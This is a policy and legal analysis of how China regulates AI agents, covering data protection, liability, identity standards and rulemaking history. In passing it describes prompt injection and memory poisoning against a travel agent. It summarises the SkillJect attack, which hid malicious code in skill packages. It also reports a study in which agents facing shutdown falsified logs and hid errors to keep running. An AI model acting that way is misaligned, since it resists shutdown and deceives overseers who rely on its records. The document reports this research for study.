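General promises of safety are also weak evidence, since the manufacturing document calls for AI that is "safe and trustworthy" too. The provisions on mainstream values, algorithmic exploitation and emotional dependence are better evidence, because an industrial planner had no reason to invent them. All three come from the CAC's earlier work, and the human-like rule had appeared only four weeks before. Filing in sensitive sectors is also much easier to propose because the CAC has run a registry since 2022.

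Industrial policy therefore best explains why the Agent Opinions exist, when they appeared and how they are organised. The earlier rules explain much of items 5 and 11. Neither explains the three classes of decision well, and these are more likely a response to risks from the technology itself. The CAC cited the risk of unauthorised action as one reason for the document, and limiting what agents may decide is the natural way to address it.

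Wang Xinrui thinks that "small-incision" legislation, meaning narrow laws on typical risks, can deal with products that change this quickly. The first such law on agents will better show how much the earlier rules matter. If the CAC bases it on filing and content review, that will be strong evidence of their influence. MIIT's November notice is evidence against that influence, because it regulates agents through device licences and product tests, which the ministry didn't need to borrow from the CAC.

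## Permissions, personal data and liability when an agent acts

General law has to settle most disputes about what agents do. The Personal Information Protection Law covers the data an agent reads and passes on. The Civil Code determines who pays for harm the agent causes. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on how judges should handle AI disputes.

### Consent, purpose and minimisation

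A company that processes personal data needs a legal ground, usually consent, which must be voluntary, explicit and informed (Article 14 of the Personal Information Protection Law). Under Article 6, the company must also have a clear and reasonable purpose, process data only in ways directly related to that purpose, and collect no more data than it requires. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that agents strain all three principles.

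Suppose a user tells her phone's assistant to order a car to a restaurant that a friend has just messaged her about. The assistant captures an image of the chat, finds the address, opens a ride-hailing app and orders the car. The user agreed to this when she set up the assistant, but her friend didn't. The law exempts people who handle data for personal or household purposes (Article 72), so the user may read the message and act on it. The exemption doesn't extend to a company whose servers analyse the image. The company also can't easily claim that it needs the friend's data to perform a contract, because this ground applies only to contracts with the person the data is about.

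Data minimisation is hard for an agent that reads screens, because a screen shows more than the task needs. If an agent books a ride to an address that a friend sent in a chat, the ride-hailing company needs only the address and a time, which the agent could send through a programming interface. An image of the chat also contains the friend's photograph, earlier messages and perhaps a notification from a clinic. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, health data, financial accounts and a person's movements all count as sensitive. A company needs a specific purpose and sufficient necessity to process them, and if it relies on consent, it must obtain that consent separately (Articles 28 and 29). But an agent can't tell whether a screen contains sensitive data until it has read it. Analysing screens on the phone and deleting each image at once would reduce the risk, though the agent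 would still take in more data than it needs.

Memory makes it easier for an agent to breach the purpose limit. Keeping the restaurant's address until the car arrives serves the task, but using it a month later to recommend places to eat is a new purpose, and a company that relies on consent has to ask the user again.

Consent is also harder to get when an agent works across apps. A company that passes personal data to another company must tell the user who will receive it and get her separate consent (Article 23). If an agent picks one of five ride-hailing services on the spot, its provider cannot name the recipient when the user sets the agent up. The provider could argue that the user is sending the data herself and that the agent is only her tool. This argument is plausible for an address she asked the agent to use, but weak for details it picked up from her screen.

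### The dispute over the Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a Nubia handset made by ZTE. The assistant read the screen and simulated taps on it, so it could work inside other companies' apps without their cooperation. This required a powerful Android permission that ordinary apps can't obtain.

Within days, some users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had logged them out or warned them about an unusual login environment. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Users reported similar problems in Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay and in some banking apps. On 5 December ByteDance announced wider limits on the assistant's use in financial apps, in some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer to active users.

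In its defence, ByteDance said the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation, didn't store screen content on its servers or use it for training, and handed sensitive steps such as payments back to the user. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered WeChat's existing security controls.

The security argument has some force, because fraudsters also use software that taps screens, and an app may not be able to distinguish their software from a helpful assistant. But the restrictions also benefited the app companies commercially. If an assistant chooses the shop, its user sees fewer advertisements and the shopping app has less influence over what she buys.

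ByteDance's promises about storage and training dealt with only part of the data problem. Collecting, using and transmitting data all count as processing, so a company that analyses a screen on its servers needs a legal ground even if it deletes the image a second later. The user's permission also doesn't settle what ByteDance owed Tencent. Both companies can cite Article 13 of the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect less than two months before the launch. Tencent can point to its ban on obtaining another company's data by getting around technical controls, and ByteDance to its ban on maliciously making services incompatible with a product that another company lawfully offers.

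ByteDance's retreat ended the immediate conflict without a ruling on either argument. The closest thing to an official answer is MIIT's November 2026 request that app developers declare whether they allow agents. This favours the apps, and it could let a large platform block its rivals' agents while allowing its own, unless the competition authorities object.

By then, companies from both sides of the dispute had signed the China Internet Association's July pact, which is meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. The first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies, according to TechNode, which mentions no sanctions for breaking the pact. Like other industry pledges, it gives regulators no power to fine, but it might still count in court, where a company that ignored a standard it had publicly accepted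 would find it harder to claim that it had been careful.

### Fault as the general rule

Chinese courts used to disagree about when the provider of a generative AI service was liable. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes two approaches. Under one, the provider was liable for infringing content regardless of the cause, and courts considered its control over the output only when assessing damages. Under the other, the provider was liable only if it was actively involved or at fault.

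A court in Hangzhou took the second approach. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025 and got inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and that the chatbot's "promise" did not express the company's intention.

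The court also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which ruled out strict product liability, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives the court's reasons: generative AI has no specific purpose to test its quality against, the provider can't properly foresee or control what it generates, and the content doesn't normally pose a high risk.

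These reasons fit agents less well. A wrong answer about a campus does little harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent with a stored bank card can spend money immediately. The company also decides which tools the agent may use, so it can foresee the kind of harm, even if not the particular mistake.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court came down on the side of fault in its 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (the AI Disputes Opinion). Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classes it as a judicial policy document, which creates no new law but carries considerable authority with judges. Article 3 makes fault the basis of liability unless a statute provides for no-fault liability or presumes fault. To decide whether someone was at fault, judges consider:

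- the setting in which the AI was used, its degree of autonomy and its transparency
- the potential risk and how far it reaches
- the precautions that developers and providers took, and those that were technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm, where the user did something wrongful with the system

The court listed autonomy as a factor but did not say that more of it raises the provider's duty of care. Greater autonomy will probably count against the provider in most cases, because the provider chose how much the agent may do without asking and the user has less chance to stop a mistake. A provider could still argue that autonomy lowers the duty, since a more autonomous system is harder to predict. The type of use also matters. In *规则转译* (2026), 孙昊亮, a vice-president of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, reads the AI Disputes Opinion as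 raising the duty of care for high-risk medical and financial applications while keeping fault as the basis of liability.

Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said at the press briefing that liability should match a party's control and duty of care, according to 刘言 (2026) in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. Li was discussing copyright, but Article 3 takes a similar approach to other harms. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, 方建中 (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, thinks the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. His criticism is fair, because Article 3 lists many factors without ranking them.

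The more detailed rules for generative AI concern content. Article 7 makes a provider liable for generated material that damages someone's reputation or privacy if the provider fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程子姣, 2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, director of the court's research office, justified this approach by arguing that a provider can't predict every prompt or check every output in advance. If the infringement is obvious, the provider may be liable even without a notice, according to 姜佩杉's (2026) account of the drafting, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*.

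Notifying the company does little for someone whose agent has already spent her money. It could help the next person harmed by the same error, though, because a company that has already received complaints about it can no longer say it didn't know.

### Cars, robots and phones

AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, are covered by product liability. Someone injured by one has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. 孙昊亮 explains that judges identify a defect by looking at the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has. Robots should fall into the same category, although the court's published examples are mostly about cars.

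Most current vehicle cases involve driver assistance, where a person is still supposed to be driving. If a defect and the driver's mistake together cause a crash, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, according to *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court can't determine the shares. The court can order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete and authentic driving records.

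An agent built into a phone is a borderline case between a product and a service. If the agent makes a mistaken payment, the buyer could argue that the phone, a product, is defective. The agent's provider could reply that the phone works and that the mistake came from a service on its servers. Courts will probably accept the provider's argument for purely financial losses, because otherwise the same mistake would bring strict liability if the agent came with the phone but fault liability if the user had installed it.

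### A payment the user did not authorise

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare yearly licences for video-editing software and report back. Instead, the assistant opens a shopping app and buys one for 2,400 yuan, using a password-free payment setting she switched on months earlier. The software downloads at once. Consumers can normally return online purchases within seven days, but that right doesn't cover downloaded digital goods, and the seller refuses a refund.

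Her contract with the seller may well be valid. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses the system. The provision most naturally applies to a shop's ordering software, but a seller could argue that it also covers a customer's agent. If that argument succeeded, she might have to honour her assistant's purchase, even though the company in Hangzhou was not bound by its chatbot's promise.

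Her best claim may be against the payment company. Article 57 of the E-Commerce Law makes the company bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove the user was at fault. The company will reply that the order came from her phone and account, under a setting she had chosen. The case would then depend on whether permission to use an account amounts to permission for every payment made from it. She should report the payment at once, because the company must then act to stop any further loss.

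She could next bring a claim against the deployer, the company that offers her the assistant. Under the fault rule, she has to prove that the assistant made the purchase, that she lost money as a result, and that the deployer was at fault. Her written instruction to "report back" and the order record should be enough to prove the first two. Her strongest evidence of fault would be that the assistant didn't ask for confirmation before it paid. The deployer would struggle to argue that such a step was impossible, since ByteDance said in 2025 that its assistant left payments to the user. She could also cite the three decision classes in the Agent Opinions as a guide to careful design, though they don't bind the judge.

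The deployer can answer a user's claim by arguing that she ticked a box allowing purchases, that her instruction was ambiguous, or that a malicious web page hijacked the assistant despite reasonable safeguards. A general disclaimer in the user agreement may not protect the deployer, because Article 497 of the Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably exempt the company that wrote them from liability. If the agreement promises that the assistant will buy only what the user approves, she can sue for breach of contract and normally won't need to prove fault.

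The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable. It has no contract with her, and it can argue that the deployer connected the model to a payment tool and left out the confirmation step. That defence is weaker if the developer knew that the model tended to buy things when asked only to compare them and didn't warn the deployer. A developer that supplied code free as open source and disclosed its functions and safety risks may escape liability altogether, according to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026).

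The shopping app's operator can argue that it received an apparently valid order and couldn't tell the assistant's tap from hers. If it had declared that it didn't allow agents, its defence would be stronger and the deployer's weaker. Its defence would be weaker if it had invited agents but given them no way to hold an order until the user approved it.

The companies hold most of the evidence. The deployer's log would show what the assistant understood, which page it read and whether it asked for approval. 姜佩杉 reports that Article 17 of the AI Disputes Opinion requires judges to guide the parties on what evidence to submit. If a company withholds electronic data without good reason, the judge can accept the other side's claim about what the data would prove. 程子姣 cautions that the rule's value will depend on how courts use it. It helps the user much less if the deployer never kept a detailed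 log. She may also decide that a lawsuit over 2,400 yuan isn't worth the trouble.

A user has an easier case against the deployer if the assistant leaks her card number than if it spends her money. She has to prove that the deployer was at fault for the spending, but under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company whose processing of personal information causes harm is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. The Supreme People's Court left such statutory exceptions in place.

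## Technical standards and digital identities for agents

A shop that receives an order from an agent often can't tell whether a program placed it or which company runs the agent. The Agent Opinions call for digital identities and traceable records, but engineers also need to know what an identity contains, who issues it and when another system must check it. The seven interconnection documents, GB/Z 185-2026, provide some of this detail. The standards authorities presented them at a press conference on 26 June 2026.

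### What an identity contains

The main official explanation of digital identities for agents is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). An agent applies to a registration service provider. If it passes verification, the provider opens an account for it, assigns it an identity code and issues credentials. Each code belongs to a single agent. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity.

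Anyone can copy an agent's identity code, just as anyone can copy the number on a licence plate. The agent can prove that the code is its own with a credential that is hard to forge, such as a digital certificate.

MIIT describes the code as hierarchical but does not list its fields. A similar design gives a good idea of what they might be: Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, a working draft that researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft divides the system into five domains that match those in the national documents almost name for name. The two designs are probably related, though they may differ in detail. In the draft, a code may contain:

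- the registration centre
- the company that provides the agent
- serial numbers for the agent and for the particular instance, or running copy
- a check code, which helps to catch errors in the other fields

If a hotel chain runs 300 copies of its booking agent, the instance number could help the chain find the copy that took a disputed booking.

A separate file describes what the agent can do, its technical characteristics and how to connect to it. A management service checks that the file has the required fields before publishing it. This check doesn't test how well the agent works, so a hotel agent with a complete description could still be bad at booking rooms.

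China is building a parallel system for robots. In May, CGTN (2026) reported on a national scheme that gives each humanoid robot a 29-digit identity code.

### One booking between two agents

Suppose the traveller from Beijing asks her travel agent for a hotel room in Chengdu on Friday night for no more than 450 yuan. The travel agent has to find and deal with a hotel chain's agent, and both are already registered. The exchange below follows the draft, and *ACPs*, an earlier paper by the same group (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), provides the details of how the agents divide up the task.

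1. **Discovery.** The travel agent sends a discovery service a description of the help it needs. The service compares this with the published descriptions and returns a ranked list of candidates.
2. **Authentication.** The travel agent picks the hotel chain's agent, and each checks the other's credential. A verification service can confirm that a credential is genuine, in date and not suspended or revoked.
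3. **Permission.** The hotel's agent decides what the travel agent may do. It might allow a booking but refuse access to other guests' records.
4. **Task.** The travel agent, which the draft calls the "leader", asks for one room on Friday within the limit. The hotel's agent, the "partner", offers a non-refundable room for 420 yuan. The two can negotiate, and the travel agent can go back to the traveller if a problem comes up.
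5. **Tool call.** The hotel's agent uses the chain's reservation system to book the room.
6. **Result.** The hotel's agent sends a confirmation, and the travel agent reports it to the traveller.

Under MIIT's explanation, the two agents must also authenticate each other before they interact. For a larger trip, the leader could form a group with airline, hotel and taxi agents, and a message service would send each message to the members.

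The rules on logging are much looser. The draft provides for agents and services to export logs "if agent monitoring is required", for troubleshooting, enforcement and audits. It recommends tamper protection and privacy controls but doesn't specify the minimum a log must contain. MIIT also promises traceability but doesn't list what an agent must record. If the log of this booking contained only the two codes and a time, it would prove that the agents had dealt with each other but wouldn't help her show that she had asked for a refundable room.

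### Whether companies have to comply

GB/Z 185-2026 is voluntary. Zhu Meina, an official in the market regulator's standards department, said that publishing it as guidance would accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error, according to 严翠 (2026) in *智能体互联“国标”发布*. By the time of the press conference, more than 50 companies were running pilots. The first pilot organisations, approved in December 2025, included Huawei, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and a subsidiary of the technology company Inspur, according to 马 in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*.

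SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that the Standardization Administration plans to make the identity code standards, which are now voluntary, mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them and provided enough feedback. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, warns that every agent operating in China may then need a compatible identifier. Standards for auditing agents and for trade between agents are also planned, but officials have not decided whether those will be mandatory.

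If regulators made only the code mandatory, companies would have to number their agents, but no one would have to check the numbers. If they also made registration and authentication mandatory, other agents might refuse to deal with an unregistered one. Either way, companies could perhaps keep using foreign protocols for the messages between agents. Liu and colleagues say that Google's Agent2Agent protocol could carry the exchanges in their design.

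### TC260's study of agent threats

Interconnection standards help agents find and recognise one another. TC260's 90-page study, published in spring 2026, covers risks within an agent and between agents. According to aisafetychina, the study followed a series of warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that had drawn a surge of attention earlier that year.

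The study sorts 11 threats by four capabilities and pairs them with countermeasures. The travel agent shows why the capabilities need separate treatment:

- **Perception:** a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to ignore its price limit.
- **Planning:** the agent books the hotel before checking whether any flight has seats.
- **Memory:** someone plants a false note that the traveller always accepts non-refundable rooms.
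- **Action:** the agent uses a payment tool that the traveller has not authorised.

These examples are illustrative and do not come from TC260's list. According to aisafetychina, the study focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's behaviour and autonomy, and ways for people to intervene. For the travel agent, these could be a payment limit and a button that stops the booking halfway through.

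TC260 proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework for agents is first on the list and will probably be published first. The six also cover security testing, secure interconnection, collaboration among several agents, and security classification of agent applications. The testing standard would fill the largest gap that model filing leaves.

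### Agents in Safety Framework 3.0

TC260's September 2026 Safety Framework devotes the longest of its three appendices to agents. Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", is nine pages long in Chinese. The other two appendices cover grading AI risks and principles for trustworthy AI.

The main text of TC260's Safety Framework describes four groups of agent risk. The first is abuse of identity and permissions, such as stolen credentials or excessive authority. The second is faulty reasoning and planning, in which an agent misunderstands its task or an attacker redirects it. The third concerns the tools an agent calls, which may be hijacked or return corrupted data. The fourth concerns memory. An agent may distort its memory or keep it for too long, and an attacker may pollute or steal it.

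Three of these groups correspond to planning, action and memory in the earlier study. Identity and permissions replace perception, and the Safety Framework discusses injected instructions under the risks of the underlying model. The change makes sense for agents that interact with one another, because an agent can read a message correctly but misidentify its sender.

The Safety Framework's general method of managing risk has four steps, which a travel company could apply as follows:

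1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists what could go wrong with the model, the ways people use it and its wider effects on society.
2. **Grade them.** The criteria are the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. An agent that books trips for two million people would rank above the same agent in a trial with 200.
3. **Match the measures to the grade.** The company might let the trial version pay small amounts alone but require approval for every payment in the public version.
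4. **Keep adjusting.** If the company adds visa applications to the service, it repeats the exercise, because the agent will now handle passports.

These criteria are broader than those in item 11 of the Agent Opinions, which grades agents by use and potential impact. An office agent that would be graded low under item 11 could get a higher grade under the Safety Framework because it is very capable or has millions of users.

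The Safety Framework isn't binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. In another CCTV News report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Testers would also change the tests and scenarios as the technology developed.

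Much of that testing doesn't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in the same report that China still lacked regular specialist tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. A company can follow the four steps and still have no reliable way to check whether its guardrails work.

### The Wuzhen convention

The Wuzhen convention of November 2026 asks companies to act before binding rules exist. CAICT led the 20 founding organisations, and Xiaomi was also among them. ChinaTechNews lists eight commitments:

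- establish ways to verify and trust agents
- build shared infrastructure to connect them
- make different developers' agents compatible
- strengthen security
- improve internal governance
- protect users' data and rights
- spread agents through traditional industries
- widen access to basic agent technology

The founding companies also agreed to take the lead in carrying out the commitments and to accept oversight from industry associations and the public. The first three commitments support the same goals as GB/Z 185-2026. Large companies could make the standard hard to avoid even if it stays voluntary. If the biggest shopping and payment platforms dealt only with registered agents, a small developer would effectively have to register.

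The convention is much weaker as a safety measure. The published commitments contain no deadline and no test that an agent must pass. Public oversight would also require the companies to publish something outsiders could check, such as the number of unauthorised payments their agents had made.

### What identities and logs can't prove

A valid credential proves which agent is on the other end of a connection, but not that the agent will do what its user wants. The table applies this distinction to the four groups of risk in the Safety Framework.

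| Risk | Example | How identities and logs help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief uses the hotel agent's credential | The registration provider can revoke it once someone notices |
| Reasoning and planning | The travel agent books the wrong Friday | A log may show where the mistake began, but authentication won't prevent it |
| Tools | A plug-in returns a false price | A log may lead to the plug-in, though both agents pass authentication |
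| Memory | A planted note changes the traveller's preferences | A log helps only if it records which memories the agent used |

An agent with a valid identity may still be unsafe if its tools are compromised. aisafetychina describes *SkillJect*, a study of "skills", add-on packages that give coding agents new abilities. The researchers hid malicious code in a package's helper scripts and wrote innocent-looking instructions that led the agent to run it. The attack succeeded 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for a simple injected command. If a registered agent installed such a package, its identity code and credential would remain valid.

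Logs can also be unreliable if an agent helps to write them. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, another study that aisafetychina summarises, tested ten advanced models in dilemmas where the agent could complete its task only through harmful action. Eight of them misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The dilemmas were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often agents will misbehave in ordinary use. The results are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

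Interconnection offers one way to check an agent's log, because an exchange between two companies' agents can leave two records. If the travel agent's log lists a room as refundable and the hotel's log lists it as non-refundable, an investigator can identify the disputed term. A separate program that records every payment would be better, because the agent couldn't alter the entries.

Someone has to watch agents perform tasks to judge their behaviour before an accident. Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG, for example, examines an agent's sequence of actions, flags unsafe ones and explains how they went wrong. Its developers released a test set of 500 human-checked interactions involving about 1,575 tools. A hotel would learn more about an unfamiliar AI travel agent from this kind of testing than from the agent's identity code.

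### What the registry could reveal

China's existing registries contain information about algorithms and models. An identity system for agents could reveal much more because agents would consult it while they work. The table lists what the operators of the services in the BUPT draft might learn.

| Service | What its operator could learn |
|---|---|
| Identity registration | Which company or person runs each agent |
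| Credential checks | Which agents deal with each other, and when |
| Discovery | What kind of help each agent is looking for |
| Group messaging | What agents tell each other, unless they encrypt it |
| Monitoring | Each recorded step of a task |

The privacy objection applies even if nobody reads messages, because searches alone can suggest a good deal about a person's life. A woman's agent might look for a hotel near a cancer hospital and, a month later, for a lawyer who handles medical negligence. A body that ran the discovery service for the whole country, or officials who could search the records of several services, could learn such things about millions of people.

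How much they could learn about individuals depends on whether the code can be traced to the user or only to the company that provides the agent. The draft's list of fields includes the provider but not the user. However, Liu and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper that each identifier be linked to the digital identity or communication identifier of the agent's owner, whether a person or a company. They suggested that trusted bodies such as telecom operators issue the identifiers, and China's main operators are state-owned. They also proposed using phone masts, GPS, IP addresses or Wi-Fi to locate users, so that agents could run faster on nearby computers.

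Revocation adds a risk of censorship. If other agents had to refuse anyone without a valid credential, officials could cut off a journalist's research agent from most online services by having its identity suspended. MIIT presents suspension as part of managing an identity over its lifetime, and its explanation mentions no right of appeal.

Supporters of registration can reply that when agents have no identities, ordinary people have no one to hold responsible. The user whose assistant bought unwanted software for 2,400 yuan has to find out which company's system placed the order. Her bank has to distinguish her assistant from a fraudster's program. If anyone could create an agent anonymously, a swindler could cheat a customer with one agent, discard it and create another. Registration makes this harder, and revoking a hijacked agent's identity can stop it before it reaches more victims.

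Some developers want agents to have identities without a central registry. *AWiki* (常, 2026) presents a system in which users control their own cryptographic identities, many operators run parts of the network, and agents exchange encrypted messages that the operators can't read. It builds on 常's Agent Network Protocol, which Liu and colleagues criticised for lacking ways to manage agents and authenticate their access. Their criticism has some merit, because a cryptographic identity can prove that the same agent has returned without showing who should pay for any damage it caused.

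Accountability justifies a reliable link from an agent to the company that provides it, but it is a much weaker reason to record everyone's searches in one place. The provider could keep the link between an agent and its user and disclose it when a court or regulator investigates a particular incident. Agents could also keep their messages encrypted and store logs with the companies involved, which would be enough to investigate the 420-yuan hotel booking. MIIT's explanation doesn't specify how long operators may keep such records or which officials may search them, and both questions will matter more if the identity code becomes mandatory.

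## Whether China develops first and regulates later

Observers often sum up China's approach to AI as "develop first, regulate later". A testable version of this claim is that officials promote a technology before companies have binding duties covering it, those duties arrive only after people have been harmed, and regulators soften their drafts before adopting them. A rule in force before the product reached the public would count against the description, as would a final text stricter than its draft.

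### Adoption targets and the timing of the rules

Of China's AI rules, those on agents best fit the description "develop first, regulate later". In August 2025, the State Council's AI Plus plan set a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. No binding rule then dealt with what an agent may do for its user, and the Agent Opinions were over eight months away. The target combines smart devices and agents in one figure, and the plan doesn't define adoption, so officials could meet much of the target by counting new phones. The plan also calls for work on AI legislation and for improvements to security assessment and filing, but it sets a percentage and a date only for adoption.

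The idea that China develops first and regulates later fits public chatbots worst. Officials had already signed the deep synthesis rule, which covers chatbots, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final text took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened Ernie, one of China's best-known chatbots, to the general public on 31 August, so most of its users got access after the rule was in force. Since then, companies have had to file public models before launch.

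| Technology | Starting point | First dedicated binding rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation feeds | The party turns against Toutiao, 2017 | 31 December 2021 | At least four years |
| Chatbots | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 13 July 2023 | About seven and a half months |
| Agents | ByteDance previews the Doubao phone assistant, 1 December 2025 | None by early December 2026 | A year so far |

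The starting points are a matter of judgement, and different ones would change the gaps. MIIT's November 2026 notice on devices with preinstalled agents could also count as a partial rule, which would make the last gap about eleven months.

He Bo, who heads the internet law research centre at CAICT, told Time Weekly in August 2026 that China's rules were keeping pace with the technology. The same interview describes regulators' response times as getting shorter. China's regulation of feeds and chatbots fits this description, but its regulation of agents so far does not. He also argued that China's main task now is to enforce its existing rules. That would help with unlabelled videos, but it would do less for someone whose agent has made an unauthorised payment, because those rules barely cover such cases.

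The prediction about harm holds for some subjects but not others. Regulators protected couriers after a magazine described the dangers of their work, and they specified labels after cloned voices became a public nuisance. But they regulated chatbots without waiting for a scandal at home. They moved fastest against the risk that a machine would expose millions of people to politically unacceptable content.

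### What changed between draft and final text

The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rule was much harsher than the text that seven agencies adopted in July.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
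| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service for the public | Services that meet the public-opinion trigger |
| Users' identity | Provider must verify it | No such duty, though the deep synthesis rule still has one |
| Illegal output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider must correct the model, with no deadline |
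| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |
| Responsibility for content | Provider is responsible as the producer | Unchanged |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Unchanged in substance |

Some of the draft duties were impossible to meet. No company can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, so a regulator who enforced that clause literally could have punished every developer in the country. Dropping the clause did the public little harm. Removing the fine had more practical effect, because regulators now need another law to impose one.

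The CAC issued the draft alone, but the NDRC and MIIT were among the agencies that signed the final text. Their involvement probably explains part of the softening, because both are responsible for industrial growth. Companies got no relief on political content, though the two agencies may not have sought any.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, the human-like rule became stricter in some ways and looser in others. aisafetychina compares the two versions article by article. The agencies narrowed the rule's scope and dropped a requirement for a person to take over the conversation when a user was at risk of suicide. They replaced it with a softer duty to intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact. A company with ten million users might have needed a large staff on call day and night to meet the draft duty, whereas software can handle much of the final one. The agencies also renamed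 a chapter on "service regulation" to put "promotion" first.

The same agencies eased the draft rule for adult services but made it stricter for children. They replaced a single mode for minors with several for different ages and banned virtual partners and relatives for minors outright. They also added a ban on content that may lead children to copy unsafe behaviour or that produces extreme emotions.

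Standards show a similar mixture. In April 2025 the Standardization Administration published three standards on generative AI security, including one on the manual labelling of training data. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that the draft required 30 percent of labelled items to serve security, meaning that they teach the model to avoid risks, and that the final version requires only 3 percent. The drafters also added a minimum of 200 items for each of 31 types of risk. If each item covers one risk, that comes to 6,200 items, which is more than 3 percent of any set smaller than about 207,000.

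The ethics review measures, by contrast, tightened the duty to set up a committee. Regulators relaxed mostly those duties that were expensive or unworkable at scale. They did not relax the rules on political content, and they made those on children stricter.

### The AI law that has not arrived

A comprehensive statute would give regulators heavier penalties than ministries can create alone. China has discussed one for years, and the official wording has changed several times:

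- **2023 and 2024:** the State Council's legislative plans promised a draft AI Law for the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee.
- **May 2025:** the State Council dropped the reference to a draft law and promised to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI.
- **March 2026:** the Standing Committee undertook only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).
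- **May 2026:** the State Council promised to accelerate *comprehensive* AI legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports.
- **July 2026:** an NDRC spokesman said the government would speed up the legislative process for an AI Law, according to TMTPost.
- **November 2026:** Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin.

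Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led one of the expert drafts, wrote in 2025 that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. According to AI Safety in China, she argues that AI needs changes throughout the legal system, so lawmakers can revise existing statutes and pass small, targeted rules while they work towards a general law.

People's Daily reports that on 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would set safety rules for self-driving cars. Lawmakers had already added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, as Article 20, in October 2025. It commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the clause is in the chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers.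 But the same amendments raised the maximum fines for some cybersecurity and content violations, and these fines also apply to AI companies.

In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions for a unified AI law were "not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should legislate by sector first and pass a unified law later, when lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. He would prioritize support for innovation, with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and tolerance for honest mistakes. But he would also strengthen algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessment by moving them from ministry rules into higher-ranking law.

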